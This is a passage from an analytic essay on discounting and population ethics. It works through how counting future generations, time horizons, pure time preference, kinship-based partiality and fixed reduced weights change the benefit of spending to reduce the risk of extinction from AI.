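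The figure of 29.5% doesn't quite match the description. Tripling the value of life in Jones's equation gives 27.4%, and reaching 29.5% takes a multiplier of about 3.7. The multiplier is probably higher because Jones reduces the value of living people's remaining years by a quarter, since they will be ten years older when the danger arrives, but doesn't reduce the value of newborns' lives. That seems reasonable, and the same effect raised the century multipliers in the constant population.

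The extra generation makes more difference when Jones's model includes the cost of all ten years of spending. A multiplier of 3 then lowers the risk at which the first dollar is worthwhile from about 2.4% to 0.8%, and a multiplier of 3.7 lowers it to about 0.65%. Both are below Jones's baseline risk of 1%, so optimal spending rises from zero to roughly 3% of GDP a year with a multiplier of 3, or 5% with a multiplier of 3.7.

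Counting one more generation wouldn't justify spending everywhere in Jones's range of inputs. A rough calculation for the corrected model suggests that the share of simulation runs with zero spending would fall from about 85% to between 55% and 60%. In the runs that still have zero spending, the risk is too low, or money reduces it too little, for one more generation to be enough.

### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

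Any fixed date seems hard to defend. With a century horizon, somebody born in December 2126 counts in full and somebody born a month later doesn't count at all, though their lives may be alike. The cut-off also moves forward as time passes. Suppose a government owns a shelter that will save people born in 2130. Those people are beyond the horizon today, so the government would sell the shelter for a dollar. In ten years they will be within the horizon, and the same government would pay a high price to buy the shelter back, though nothing about the people will have changed.

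Longtermists would add that the horizon excludes nearly everything of value. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, take $10^{16}$ as a low estimate of the expected number of future lives and place only about $10^8$ of them in the next hundred years, or 0.000001% of the total. The $10^8$ figure looks like a slip, because more than $10^8$ babies are born every year. With 12 billion births in the century, the share is about 0.0001%. Either share is too small for anyone who accepts $10^{16}$ to treat a century horizon as an approximation to counting everyone.

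The exact date often makes no difference. Extending the horizon from 50 to 200 years lowers the break-even probability in the running example from 0.37% to 0.14%, counting whole lives, so someone who puts the risk at 5% doesn't need to choose an exact date. But at a risk of 1%, the corrected version of Jones's model justifies spending only if the multiplier is above about 2.4. With a constant population, reaching that multiplier takes a horizon of 96 years if only life-years before the cut-off count, or 56 years if whole lives do. A government that counted only life-years before the cut-off would spend nothing with a 90-year horizon but something with a 100-year horizon, so it would need a good reason for its choice.

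A gradual taper removes the sudden drop. Suppose the weight on each new birth falls in a straight line from 1 today to 0 in 200 years. The total is the same as for 100 years of births at full weight, so the multiplier is still 3.5. If people born in the next 30 years get full weight, those born in the 30 years after that get half, those born in the 30 years after that get a quarter, and so on, the multiplier is 2.5. Tapering therefore gives much the same answers as a sharp horizon without treating near-identical people so differently, but the choice of how steep to make the taper is still arbitrary.

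Even a small weight on remote generations can add a lot to the multiplier. Schwitzgebel says he cares only dimly about his remote descendants, but about as much for those a thousand generations away as for those sixty away. If "dimly" means a weight of one in a thousand, and the population stays constant for a million years, those remote people add 25 to the multiplier, about ten times what the coming century adds.

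Schwitzgebel replies that humanity probably won't last that long. He expects future generations to have even more dangerous technology than we do, and suggests an extinction risk of perhaps 1% or more per century. At exactly 1%, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average, and the remote descendants would add only 0.25 to the multiplier. That figure also depends on the reduced weight, since 10,000 years at full weight would still give a multiplier of about 250. Even a small chance of permanent safety undermines the argument from a short future. When a commenter on the essay suggested a 1% chance, Schwitzgebel accepted that this might be reasonable, for instance if people spread out among the stars, and that in that case the argument isn't enough on its own.

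The other way to defend a horizon is to set it where prediction fails. In The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, Schwitzgebel argues that we can guess the total good and bad consequences of our actions over the next hundred years, and maybe the next thousand, but not over a billion. If the unforeseeable benefits of an action are as likely as the unforeseeable harms, they cancel out, leaving only the consequences we can predict. This horizon depends on what we can know, so it doesn't require us to say that later people matter less. However, it isn't very precise, and the multiplier rises from 3.5 to 26 if the horizon is a thousand years instead of a hundred.

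The argument from unpredictability also fits extinction less well than other events. Nobody can say how a tax reform today will affect people in the year 2300, but if everyone dies in 2035, we know there will be no people in 2300. We can't predict what happens if humanity survives. Those later lives might be bad, or preventing one disaster might clear the way for a worse one. Schwitzgebel suggests, without recommending war, that a nuclear war now might improve humanity's long-run chances by delaying more dangerous technology and teaching a fearsome lesson. Someone who looked only at the very long run and thought this 51% likely might have to favour the war. Someone with a century horizon would not, because we know the war would be terrible for us, our children and our grandchildren.

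But giving later people no weight at all is justified only if the good and bad possibilities balance almost exactly. Suppose someone thinks it slightly more likely than not that people in the centuries after 2126 will have lives worth living, so that in expectation each of their life-years is worth a tenth of one of ours. A thousand years of such lives would then add 2.5 to the multiplier, as much as the entire coming century.

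## The argument over valuing later welfare less

A weight that shrinks a little every year avoids the sudden drop at a horizon. Economists have used such yearly rates in their models since the 1920s, but nearly all moral philosophers who have written about the practice reject it. A few have recently defended it, mostly by appealing to what we owe the people closest to us.

### Other reasons to discount

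In *Discounting the Future* (1994), John Broome uses "pure discounting" to mean giving less weight to well-being itself because it comes later. Most everyday discounting applies to goods or money and is based on facts that tend to accompany a later date, rather than on the date itself.

One reason to give less weight to later financial gains is that future people may be richer, and an extra $1,000 does less good for a rich person than for a poor one. This reason doesn't apply to extinction, where future people would lose their whole lives, and a richer life is if anything a greater loss. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek add that, as a matter of fairness, we needn't take on the burden of helping the future poor if a rich future society can look after them itself. But extinction would prevent that society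 from existing.

Future people may also never exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Derek Parfit argues that this is a reason to adjust the probability of later harms but not their importance. If we expect medicine to find a remedy for radiation within 400 years, deaths from a leak in 400 years are less likely, but they would matter just as much if they happened. Beard and Kaczmarek note that when a decision affects the risk of extinction, the adjustment should include only the background risk, which is the risk the decision doesn't affect. If someone valuing a programme to prevent AI from killing everyone discounted future generations because AI might kill everyone, they would be treating that danger as a reason not to prevent it.

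Finally, people can invest money. If a policy will cause genetic deformities and we intend to compensate each affected child, we need to set aside much less today for a child born in twenty years than for one born next year, because the money can grow in the meantime. Parfit replies that this matters only if somebody pays the compensation, which nobody could do after an extinction.

Christian Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, likewise separates the ethical argument from the one about growth, and finds that neither makes a discount rate a useful guide to climate policy. The argument about growth mostly does not apply to extinction, which leaves the ethical one.

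### The case that dates don't matter

Henry Sidgwick held, in *The Methods of Ethics*, that from a universal point of view the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed impatience on a defective "telescopic faculty" and wanted the state to partly protect the future from it. Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the starting point of modern discounting theory, calls discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributes it to weak imagination. Twenty years later Roy Harrod described pure time preference as a polite expression for rapacity.

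Ramsey was less strict in a talk to a private Cambridge society, where he said that the eventual death of everything was so far off that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) credits the economist Ken-Ichi Akao with one explanation, that Ramsey was describing a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

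Discount rates within a life and between generations can reasonably differ. If you want something good this year rather than in eight years, your impatience may be irrational, but it is still your preference, and people who think welfare consists in getting what you want have some reason to respect it. According to Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), that reason doesn't apply between generations, because the people who make the sacrifice are not the people who benefit.

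Parfit's own claim is that a difference in timing is "in itself morally neutral". To see what denying it involves, take a constant rate of 1.5% a year:

| Years from now | Lives that count as much as one life today |
|---|---|
| 47 | 2 |
| 100 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1,710 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1,530 | 8 billion |

In about fifteen centuries, then, one person today would outweigh a world as populous as ours. Higher rates get there sooner. Parfit says that at 5% one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (Compounding gives slightly under 300 million, which is hardly more comfortable.)

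Tyler Cowen and Parfit, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), reverse the example and ask you to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra wanted another helping of dessert. Parfit also compares time with space. Our families and fellow citizens mostly live near us, but nobody concludes that we may care less about people by some percentage for each yard between us.

A constant discount rate also gives different weights to people who are alive now. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that at 3% a year, with 25 years between generations, the whole lives of people over 50 count twice as much as their children's. Maya Eden's *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, choosing a discount rate for future generations also means choosing how to weigh today's age groups, and that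 caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. So someone who wants to discount only the unborn needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to today's children.

### Arrow and the limits of sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that equal weighting would demand too much of the present generation. If society lasts for ever and later welfare counts in full, each dollar saved helps infinitely many people, so saving is nearly always better than spending. Arrow (1996) calculated that the present generation would have to save at least two-thirds of its income, and called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain". Joseph Heath similarly argues in *Positive Social Time Preference* that a zero rate of time preference, taken literally, has implications that are either absurd or extremely radical. Arrow defends discounting on the grounds that a generation has only a limited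 duty to sacrifice itself for others, and a positive rate keeps the demands on it within bounds. This defence doesn't require later people to be worth less.

Parfit accepts that there may be a limit to how much we must sacrifice for future people, and thinks we should state it directly. Suppose the same sacrifice could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. A discount rate could still favour preventing the minor one, even though preventing the major one would demand no extra sacrifice.

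This reply seems right, and it matters for the break-even probability because a limit on sacrifice restricts how much a society must spend without reducing what a given programme achieves. The programme in the running example costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years, far below two-thirds of income, so Arrow's argument gives no reason to discount its benefits. The argument does help rebut the claim that a multiplier in the thousands would oblige us to spend almost everything we have.

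### From partiality to a positive rate

Arrow was also among several economists who suggested defending time preference by appeal to partiality, meaning greater concern for the people to whom one is close. Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, works this out in detail. (The symbol 𝛿 stands for the pure rate of time preference. The title quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who rejects such a rate but thought this argument had "some traction".) The argument runs roughly as follows:

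1. Caring more about one person than another doesn't imply that the other has a lower moral status. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, and doesn't expect everyone to feel the same.
2. Ordinary morality permits parents to put their children's interests far ahead of strangers', and sometimes requires it.
3. It permits partiality to grandchildren too, but less of it, and less again for each more distant relation.
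4. The next generation consists of our children, or our nephews and nieces if we have none, and the following generation consists of their children. So we may give each generation less weight than the one before.
5. People born later are nearly always more distant relatives, so weights that fall with kinship look much like weights that fall with time. That gives a positive rate of pure time preference, although the date is only a stand-in for a place in the family tree.

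So far the argument covers only a person's own descendants. A Dane with no relatives in Bangladesh is no more closely related to a Bangladeshi alive today than to one born in 2150, so kinship is no reason for the Dane to favor the first. Mogensen thinks this limitation is serious for climate policy, where rich countries would pay much of the cost and people in poor countries would get much of the benefit.

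Mogensen considers what groups have reason to do. Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are all drowning. Neither woman can rescue anyone alone, but together they can save two people. It seems clear that they should save Kasei and Nikki. Yet Hiroko's own ties give her no reason to prefer Nikki to Zoya, and Nadezhda's give her no reason to prefer Kasei to Zoya, so the reason to save that pair belongs to the two women together. Mogensen suggests that everyone now alive could share a reason of this kind to favour nearer generations, because every future person is a descendant of all of us taken together, and the next generation is closer to us than later ones. Mogensen mentions risks from AI as a problem where this shared reason could apply, because they call for internationally coordinated action.

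This is the shakiest step, as Mogensen partly concedes. The world's population can't make decisions as one body, and a parent's reasons don't automatically apply to a larger group that isn't anyone's parent. But the conclusion may hold even if the group has no reasons of its own. If people who each cared most about their own nearest descendants had to agree on a common policy, they would probably give each generation less weight than the one before.

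### Lloyd's bunker

Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, makes a stronger claim than Mogensen, who treats time as a stand-in for kinship. Lloyd argues that nearness in time itself always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, and that we are sometimes required to save a smaller group of people instead of a larger one because the smaller group is closer to us in time.

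In Lloyd's main example, a woman trapped in a bunker for life can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people think she should stop the earlier one. Pigou's diagnosis doesn't easily explain this judgment away, because it isn't obvious that we picture 5,000 strangers today more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers in seventy years.

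The example supports only a small discount, though, because any rate above 0.26% a year makes 5,000 lives now outweigh 6,000 in seventy years. Some people may also be assuming, against the instructions, that someone will find a way to deal with the second missile in the meantime. Their preference would then partly reflect the probability that the later deaths happen, rather than a lower value placed on later lives.

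Lloyd explains the intuition with what he calls regions of moral concern. You can have duties only about events you can still influence, and this region shrinks over time because nobody can change the past. You share almost all of your region with somebody living next week, but somebody living in seventy years can do nothing about most of what will happen in your lifetime. Lloyd thinks sharing responsibility for the same events is a relationship, somewhat like friendship, that can create special obligations. The idea also answers Parfit's comparison with space, because our overlap with people we could save at the same future moment doesn't depend on where they are.

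It is hard to see why this relationship should matter much. Friends and relatives usually know each other and share a history, while two strangers alive in the same decade may have nothing else in common. Mogensen considers a similar tie, living through the same historical moment, and judges it too weak to matter much. Lloyd also grants that he can't yet define the degree of overlap precisely, and that the argument doesn't apply to beings who can't have duties.

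### A constant rate, or a fall and then a level

Neither defence supports the constant rate that economists use. Parfit granted that we might care more about our children than about our grandchildren, but saw no reason to care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. Mogensen agrees, arguing that kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody. This extra concern fades as the tie weakens, but the basic concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today.

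In a hypothetical example, we give ourselves ten times the weight of a stranger. One part of that weight is basic concern and nine parts are extra, and the extra part halves with each 30-year generation.

| Generation | Weight relative to ours | Yearly rate since the generation before |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.55 | 2.0% |
| Grandchildren | 0.33 | 1.8% |
| Great-grandchildren | 0.21 | 1.4% |
| Fifth | 0.13 | 0.7% |
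| Tenth | 0.10 | 0.03% |

After 300 years, the weight on welfare is a tenth and has almost stopped falling. With a constant annual discount rate of 2%, it would be about 1/400 by then and would keep falling.

How low the floor should be depends on how partial we may be among people alive now. A constant discount rate of 1.5% a year would make people 500 years away count for 1/1,710 as much as us, which is permissible only if we may also prefer one of our own to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen calls that "an excessive degree of clan loyalty" and suggests that, leaving aside the background risk of extinction, the weight should never fall below 1/500. Even with that floor, the hundred trillion expected people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate would count for 25 times as much as everyone alive today.

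Lloyd also wants a floor, though a lower one, because a constant discount rate makes saving one person today better than saving a billion people at some sufficiently distant date. He compares a $3,500 donation that saves one life from malaria with the same sum spent on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology, which on the most optimistic estimate adds 500 future lives in expectation. The malaria donation is better if lives in the remote future count for clearly less than 1/500 as much as present ones, and Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that they do. The two defenders therefore disagree about whether the floor is above or below roughly 1/500, and neither derives his answer from a theory. Mogensen's method seems safer, since most people have firmer views about living strangers than about people a million years away.

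A known drawback of a falling discount rate is that people can foresee that their plans will later look wrong. With the weights in the table, we would rather prevent 1,100 deaths in 2330 than 1,000 deaths in 2300, but people alive in 2300 would want the opposite. Broome considers such reversals irrational. Mogensen replies that the later decision-makers are different people with different relatives, so nobody is being inconsistent. Lloyd defends such reversals even within one life. He argues that a man whose wife is an archaeologist has reason to commit his donations permanently to her museum, even if he knows he will one day be widowed, marry a cancer researcher, and want to fund her work instead.

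### Whether a government may be partial

Parfit finds it natural to say that the US government should be especially concerned about its own citizens, then about their children, and somewhat less about their grandchildren. But he doesn't think voters can settle whether later welfare should count for less by caring less about the future. A majority might want an aggressive war and care nothing for the foreigners it would kill, but that wouldn't show they were right not to care.

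He also exempts the infliction of grave harms. If fallout from a nuclear test will kill several people, the government may not move the test to the Indian Ocean so that it kills foreigners instead. Mogensen disagrees about harm in general, since most of us would find it much harder to justify diverting a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger. Paying for protection against somebody else's AI system doesn't inflict harm, so the exemption would matter more for a government that built the dangerous system itself.

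National partiality has an awkward consequence for cost-benefit analysis. If the floor for remote descendants is the weight of a living stranger, a government that gives Americans' remote descendants a tenth of a living American's weight should give living foreigners a tenth too. There are about 23 foreigners for every American, so at equal values per life this would more than triple the benefit of an American safety programme, even before counting anyone unborn. Many official analyses give foreigners no weight. A government that does the same can let the weight of its citizens' remote descendants fall to zero too, but it then gives up the concern for everybody that the floor was based on.

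Partiality is also mostly optional. A parent may buy an expensive present for a child, or buy a cheaper one and give the difference to a charity for children in extreme poverty. Mogensen thinks we are required to favour closer relatives somewhat, but much less than we are allowed to, and that favouring ourselves over our descendants is entirely optional. A government could therefore defend a range of weights on these grounds, and it would do nothing wrong by counting future people in full to justify a fairly cheap programme.

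### People who might never exist

The argument from partiality concerns only how to treat people who exist or will exist. Hiroko should save her child Kasei before a stranger, but it doesn't follow that she had a reason to have Kasei, or that she has failed any child she never conceived. A weight can only scale a loss, so before discounting the absence of later generations, one has to decide whether it is a loss and how large.

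Lloyd recognises this when he discusses extinction. He grants longtermists, for the sake of argument, that the duty to bring people with good lives into existence is as strong as the duty to save the same number of people, and that it fades with time in the same way. Someone who denies that the two duties are equally strong does not need the assumption about fading.

Someone who accepts the first might still doubt that partiality works the same way here. Perhaps our ties to our grandchildren give us an extra reason to want them to exist. Or perhaps a tie requires both people to exist, so nobody has a special relationship with a grandchild who is never born. Everyone whose existence an extinction prevented would then get the weight of a stranger from the start, with no gradual decline. Lloyd's version seems to have the same implication, since someone who never lives faces no decisions to share.

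One can also accept every step of Mogensen's argument and still hold that never being born is no loss to anyone. The multiplier then stays at or near 1 whatever the discount rate.

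## Turning a rate of time preference into a multiplier

Suppose someone counts the absence of later generations as a loss but also accepts a positive pure rate of time preference. To find their break-even probability, we need to turn that rate into a multiplier, which requires assumptions about population and welfare. Under the simplest assumptions, a rate of 1.5% a year gives a multiplier of about 2.4, close to that of a century horizon, and a rate of 0.1% gives about 26.

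### The formula

Take the constant population used for the horizons, in which everyone lives for 80 years and every life-year is equally good. A life-year that comes $t$ years from now gets the weight $e^{-dt}$, where $d$ is the yearly rate. (This is the continuous version of $1/(1+\rho)^t$, and at low rates the two are almost identical.)

Because the population never changes, each future year contains one life-year for every person alive today. The discounted total per head is therefore

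$$\int_0^\infty e^{-dt}\,dt = \frac{1}{d}$$

That total includes the years that today's people will live. Their number falls in a straight line to zero over 80 years, so a share $1 - t/80$ of them is still alive after $t$ years, and their discounted years per head come to

$$\int_0^{80}\left(1-\frac{t}{80}\right)e^{-dt}\,dt = \frac{1}{d}-\frac{1-e^{-80d}}{80d^2}$$

The multiplier is the first quantity divided by the second.

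At a rate of 1%, for example, the total is 1/0.01, or 100 years per head. Since $e^{-0.8}$ is 0.449, the amount to subtract for people alive today is 0.551/0.008, or 68.8 years, which leaves 31.2. The multiplier is 100/31.2, or 3.2, and the break-even probability in the running example falls from 0.83% to 0.26%.

| Yearly rate | Discounted years per head, everyone | Discounted years per head, people alive today | Multiplier | Break-even probability |
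|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 39.0 | 25.7 | 0.032% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 35.2 | 5.7 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 100 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 0.26% |
| 1.5% | 66.7 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 0.35% |
| 3% | 33.3 | 20.7 | 1.6 | 0.52% |

### Why the low rates matter most

Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% doubles the multiplier, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by eight. At 3%, the weight on a life-year halves every 23 years, so 62% of discounted life-years belong to people already alive. At 0.1%, the weight halves about every 690 years, and people alive today have 4% of the total.

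For rates up to about 1%, the multiplier is close to $1/(40d) + 2/3$, so halving the rate nearly doubles the multiplier. Saying that the right rate is "close to zero" is therefore too vague to determine a break-even probability, because the multiplier at 0.1% is more than four times the multiplier at 0.5%.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found the same pattern when they estimated the cost of saving a life-year by strengthening health systems against diseases that could cause extinction. With the highest of their risk estimates and no discounting, a life-year cost between $0.13 and $5. A 1% discount rate raised that to between $770 and $30,000, a factor of about 6,000. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% less than doubled the cost.

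### A rate as a horizon

Discounting at rate $d$ gives the same total as counting $1/d$ years at full weight, so a 1% rate resembles a 100-year horizon and a 0.1% rate a 1,000-year horizon. The multipliers are close but not identical. A 1% rate gives 3.2, while a 100-year horizon gives 2.5 if only life-years before the cut-off count and 3.5 if whole lives count.

The match with the whole-life count is exact if people have a constant chance of dying each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) sets that chance at 1 in 40, which gives people alive today an average of 40 years left (a world life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded). Their discounted years are $1/(1/40 + d)$ per person, and the multiplier is $1 + 1/(40d)$, the same as for a whole-life horizon of $1/d$ years. The straight-line assumption is more realistic about ageing, but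 the choice changes the multiplier by at most about a third of a point.

The rate can also be read as a risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a constant yearly chance of human extinction works like a discount rate. A purely selfish person also discounts for their own death, while a family line of constant size, in which births replace deaths, discounts only for extinction. So someone who uses a 1% rate values the future as if everyone counted in full but the world had a 1% chance of ending each year, and so would last about 100 years on average.

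The pure rate of time preference and the annual background extinction risk add together to give $d$. With a pure rate of 0.1% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, $d$ is 0.2% and the multiplier falls from 25.7 to 13.2. At a pure rate of 1.5%, the same risk lowers the multiplier only from 2.4 to 2.3. Background risk also limits the multiplier for people who reject pure time preference. The Effective Altruism Forum's *the discount rate is not zero* includes a guess that misaligned AI systems could pose an extinction risk of 1% to 5% per century even after somebody has built an aligned one. If a risk of 5% per century lasted indefinitely, the multiplier would be about 50, compared with 250 for Schwitzgebel's 1% per century.

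Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. This seems right for background risk, but not for the risk that the programme reduces, which Beard and Kaczmarek rightly leave out of the discount rate.

A rate and a horizon can give very different multipliers if the distant future is very different from the present. About 37% of the discounted total comes from more than $1/d$ years away, and a horizon of $1/d$ years excludes that part. Suppose the population grows a hundredfold 300 years from now, perhaps because people settle other planets. The multiplier then rises from 3.2 to 19 with a 1% rate, but doesn't change with a century horizon.

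### What changes the multiplier

The table is for an immediate catastrophe. If the catastrophe is ten years away, the multiplier at 1.5% rises from 2.4 to 3.0, just as the century multipliers rose. Discounting for the ten-year wait makes no difference, because it reduces everyone's value by the same proportion. The delay matters in the corrected version of Jones's model, where the catastrophe is ten years away and a 1% risk justifies some spending only if the multiplier is above about 2.4. The multiplier is that high only at rates below about 2.1%, compared with about 1.5% for an immediate catastrophe.

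**Population growth** offsets the rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) explains that if the population grows at a yearly rate $n$ and we care about total welfare, we should in effect discount at $d - n$. With a 1% rate and permanent growth of 0.5%, the multiplier is about 6.1 instead of 3.2. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, the multiplier is about 2.3. Permanent growth of 1% or more would cancel a 1% rate and leave no finite total, but UN demographers expect the population to peak this century. Someone who cares only about average welfare would not adjust for population size.

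**Rising welfare** makes little difference at ordinary rates and a very large one at low rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics, values a year of life at 2 plus the logarithm of income, with today's income set to 1. A year of life for someone ten times as rich is then worth about 4.3, or 2.2 times as much as a year today. If income grows by 1% a year, the discounted total, measured in years as good as today's, becomes

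$$\frac{1}{d}+\frac{0.005}{d^2}$$

At a rate of 1.4%, that comes to about 95 years, compared with 71 if welfare stays constant. At 0.054%, it is about 19,000 years instead of 1,850.

People alive today would share in the early growth, so the multiplier rises by somewhat less than the total does. At a 1.5% rate of time preference it goes from 2.4 to 2.9, and at 0.1% from 25.7 to about 136. The figure of 136 depends on growth continuing for a very long time. After a thousand years of 1% growth, people would be about 20,000 times as rich as today, and a formula based on today's incomes may no longer describe their welfare.

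Advanced AI might raise growth far above 1%, and then the result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner describe this with a parameter $\theta$, which is higher when the value falls faster. If consumption grows at a yearly rate $g$ forever, total welfare is finite only when the discount rate exceeds $(1-\theta)g$. With $\theta$ at 0.7 and growth of 30% a year, the discount rate would have to exceed 9%, well above the 0.2% to 5% they test. They prefer values of $\theta$ above 1, for which welfare at any one time has an upper limit however rich people become, so any positive discount rate keeps total welfare finite.

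**Longer lives** lower the multiplier. In a population of constant size, the total is $1/d$ years per head however long each person lives, but when people live longer, more of those years belong to people who are already alive. At a rate of 1.5%, increasing the lifespan from 80 to 100 years lowers the multiplier from 2.4 to 2.1.

Bostrom considers a much larger change. If superintelligent AI made it possible to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. At a rate of 1.5%, and with the 1-in-40 assumption for deaths today, the discounted years of people now alive would rise from 25 to 64 per head, out of a total of 66.7. The multiplier would fall from 2.7 to 1.05. But the programme would be worth just as much as before to someone who counts everybody, with a break-even probability of 0.31% in both cases. For someone who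 counts only people alive today, the break-even probability would drop from 0.83% to 0.33%. So if a safe transition to advanced AI really did bring such long lives, the two would have almost nothing left to disagree about at this rate. (At 0.1% the multiplier would still be 1.7.)

**A declining rate** can greatly raise the multiplier, because the rate after the first century determines most of the total. If the rate is 1.5% for 100 years and 0.1% after that, the multiplier is 9.9, about four times what a constant 1.5% gives, even though people alive today and their children are discounted the same way in both cases. If the rate eventually falls to zero, as it does with Mogensen's kinship weights once they level off, the multiplier has no upper limit unless the population dies out or background risk limits the total.

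Uncertainty about the right rate is one reason to use a declining one. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that we should average the weights that different rates imply, not the rates. Since the weights from high rates soon shrink to almost nothing, the lowest plausible rate largely determines the average weight on the distant future. According to *the discount rate is not zero*, there is wide agreement on something like this conclusion, though people still dispute the reasons for it and the conditions under which it holds. Suppose someone thinks rates of 0.1% and 3% are equally likely to be right. The average of the two multipliers is 13.6, which is what a constant rate of 0.19% would give. Averaging the rates would give 1.55% and a multiplier of only 2.3.

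### Discounting between generations but not within a life

The table discounts a living person's old age at the same rate as the life of somebody born next century. The arguments from kinship support only a weight that depends on generation, so people who accept them may want to discount by date of birth and give every year of a person's life the same weight.

In the constant population, the $N/80$ babies born each year add $N$ life-years. Discounting these life-years by date of birth gives a total of $1/d$ for each person alive today. People alive today have an average of 40 years left, which are not discounted. At 1.5%, future people together count for 66.7 ÷ 40 = 1.7 times as much as people alive today. Including today's people makes the multiplier 2.7, and the break-even probability is 0.31%, compared with 0.35% in the table.

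The difference is small, but many economic models can't represent it because they treat society as one household that lives forever. In *Trading Off Generations*, Schneider, Traeger and Winkler (2010) object that such models leave the moral assumptions behind the rate unclear and omit how generations alive at the same time share resources. They conclude that a model has to include people's life cycles explicitly.

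Discounting by date of birth gives different weights to people who are alive at the same time. *Equity between overlapping generations* uses this overlap to argue for a zero rate. If we weigh everyone alive at any given moment equally, and accept some standard conditions on social choices, then we have to weigh all people equally, whenever they were born. A defender of kinship weights would presumably reject the premise that everyone alive at the same time should count equally.

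### Counting people's impatience twice

The value of a statistical life already includes discounting. When people say what they would pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, the amount reflects how much they care *now* about being alive at 70. In Jones's model, the value of remaining life is the sum of future years' welfare, with each year counting for 1% less than the year before. The 120 years of consumption in the running example is therefore already discounted, and discounting it again would count the same impatience twice.

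At 3%, an average living person's remaining 40 years shrink to 20.7 discounted years. Reducing the value of a statistical life in the same proportion would nearly halve it and raise the break-even probability for people alive today from 0.83% to 1.6% for no good reason. A related mistake is to divide the discounted total for everyone by the *undiscounted* 40 years. At 3%, that gives a multiplier of 33.3/40, or 0.83, which can't be right if future lives are worth living. The correct procedure is to leave the value of present lives at 120 and use discounted years only for the ratio between everyone and people alive today.

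The same problem arises when officials turn the value of a life into a value per life-year. If a life is worth $10 million and the person has 40 years left, each undiscounted year is worth $250,000. Discounting those years at 3% then reduces the value of the life to $5.8 million. Keeping it at $10 million requires a value of about $430,000 per discounted year. In *The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand*, one method of valuing the years of life that children lost gave a total between NZ$1.117 billion and NZ$1.120 billion at every discount rate from 0% to 8%, while the other gave a total that fell rapidly as the rate rose. One would expect a stable total if the value per year is adjusted to match the discount rate.

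People's own impatience may also differ from the rate that a government applies between generations. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year, while economists typically use around 5% in models of the whole economy. Fortunately, the gap has only a limited effect on the multiplier. Let $R$ be the value of a newborn's life divided by the value of an average living person's remaining life, both at the rate people use for themselves. Then

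$$m = 1+\frac{R}{80d}$$

where $d$ is now only the rate between generations. If people are perfectly patient, $R$ is 80/40, or 2. If they are extremely impatient, the later decades count for almost nothing and $R$ is close to 1. At a rate of 1% between generations, the multiplier is 3.5 for perfectly patient people, 2.8 if they discount their own lives at 3%, and 2.3 if they discount them at 33%.

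Discounting also lowers the value of Jones's extra generation. At the model's rate of 1% a year, a newborn's life is worth 1.67 times the remaining life of a 40-year-old, rather than twice as much. The extra generation would then raise the multiplier to about 2.7 instead of 3, before any allowance for richer or longer lives.

The formula also covers people who respect each person's impatience within their own life but see no reason to discount between generations, a view Marginal Revolution's argument supports. For them, $d$ includes only the background risk of extinction. Even if everyone discounted their own future at 33%, a background risk of 0.01% a year would give a multiplier of about 130.

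## Giving future people a fixed reduced weight

A fixed reduced weight, unlike one that falls with time, is the same for someone born in 2130 as for someone born in the year 20,000. People arrive at such weights in several ways. Some hold that failing to create a happy person is a loss, but a smaller one than a death. Others are unsure whether unborn people count at all, and weight each possible answer by how likely they think it is. Others think that each additional person matters less as the population grows. A government might also ask how much its citizens would pay to benefit future generations, which is presumably some of what they have but not all of it.

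If $w$ is the weight, the multiplier is

$$m = 1 + w \times \frac{\text{future life-years counted}}{\text{life-years of people alive today}}$$

In the constant population, a 100-year horizon contains 100 life-years for each person alive today. Living people account for 40 of them and future people for 60, so the ratio of future to present life-years is 1.5. With half weight, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and the running example's break-even probability is 0.48%. Full weight gives 0.33%, and a weight of a tenth gives 0.72%. Within a century horizon, the choice of weight can't matter very much, because even weights of 0 and 1 give break-even probabilities that differ by a factor of only 2.5.

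### A small weight on a very large future

A weight of 1% sounds like a way of nearly ignoring future people. Whether it is depends on how many of them there are.

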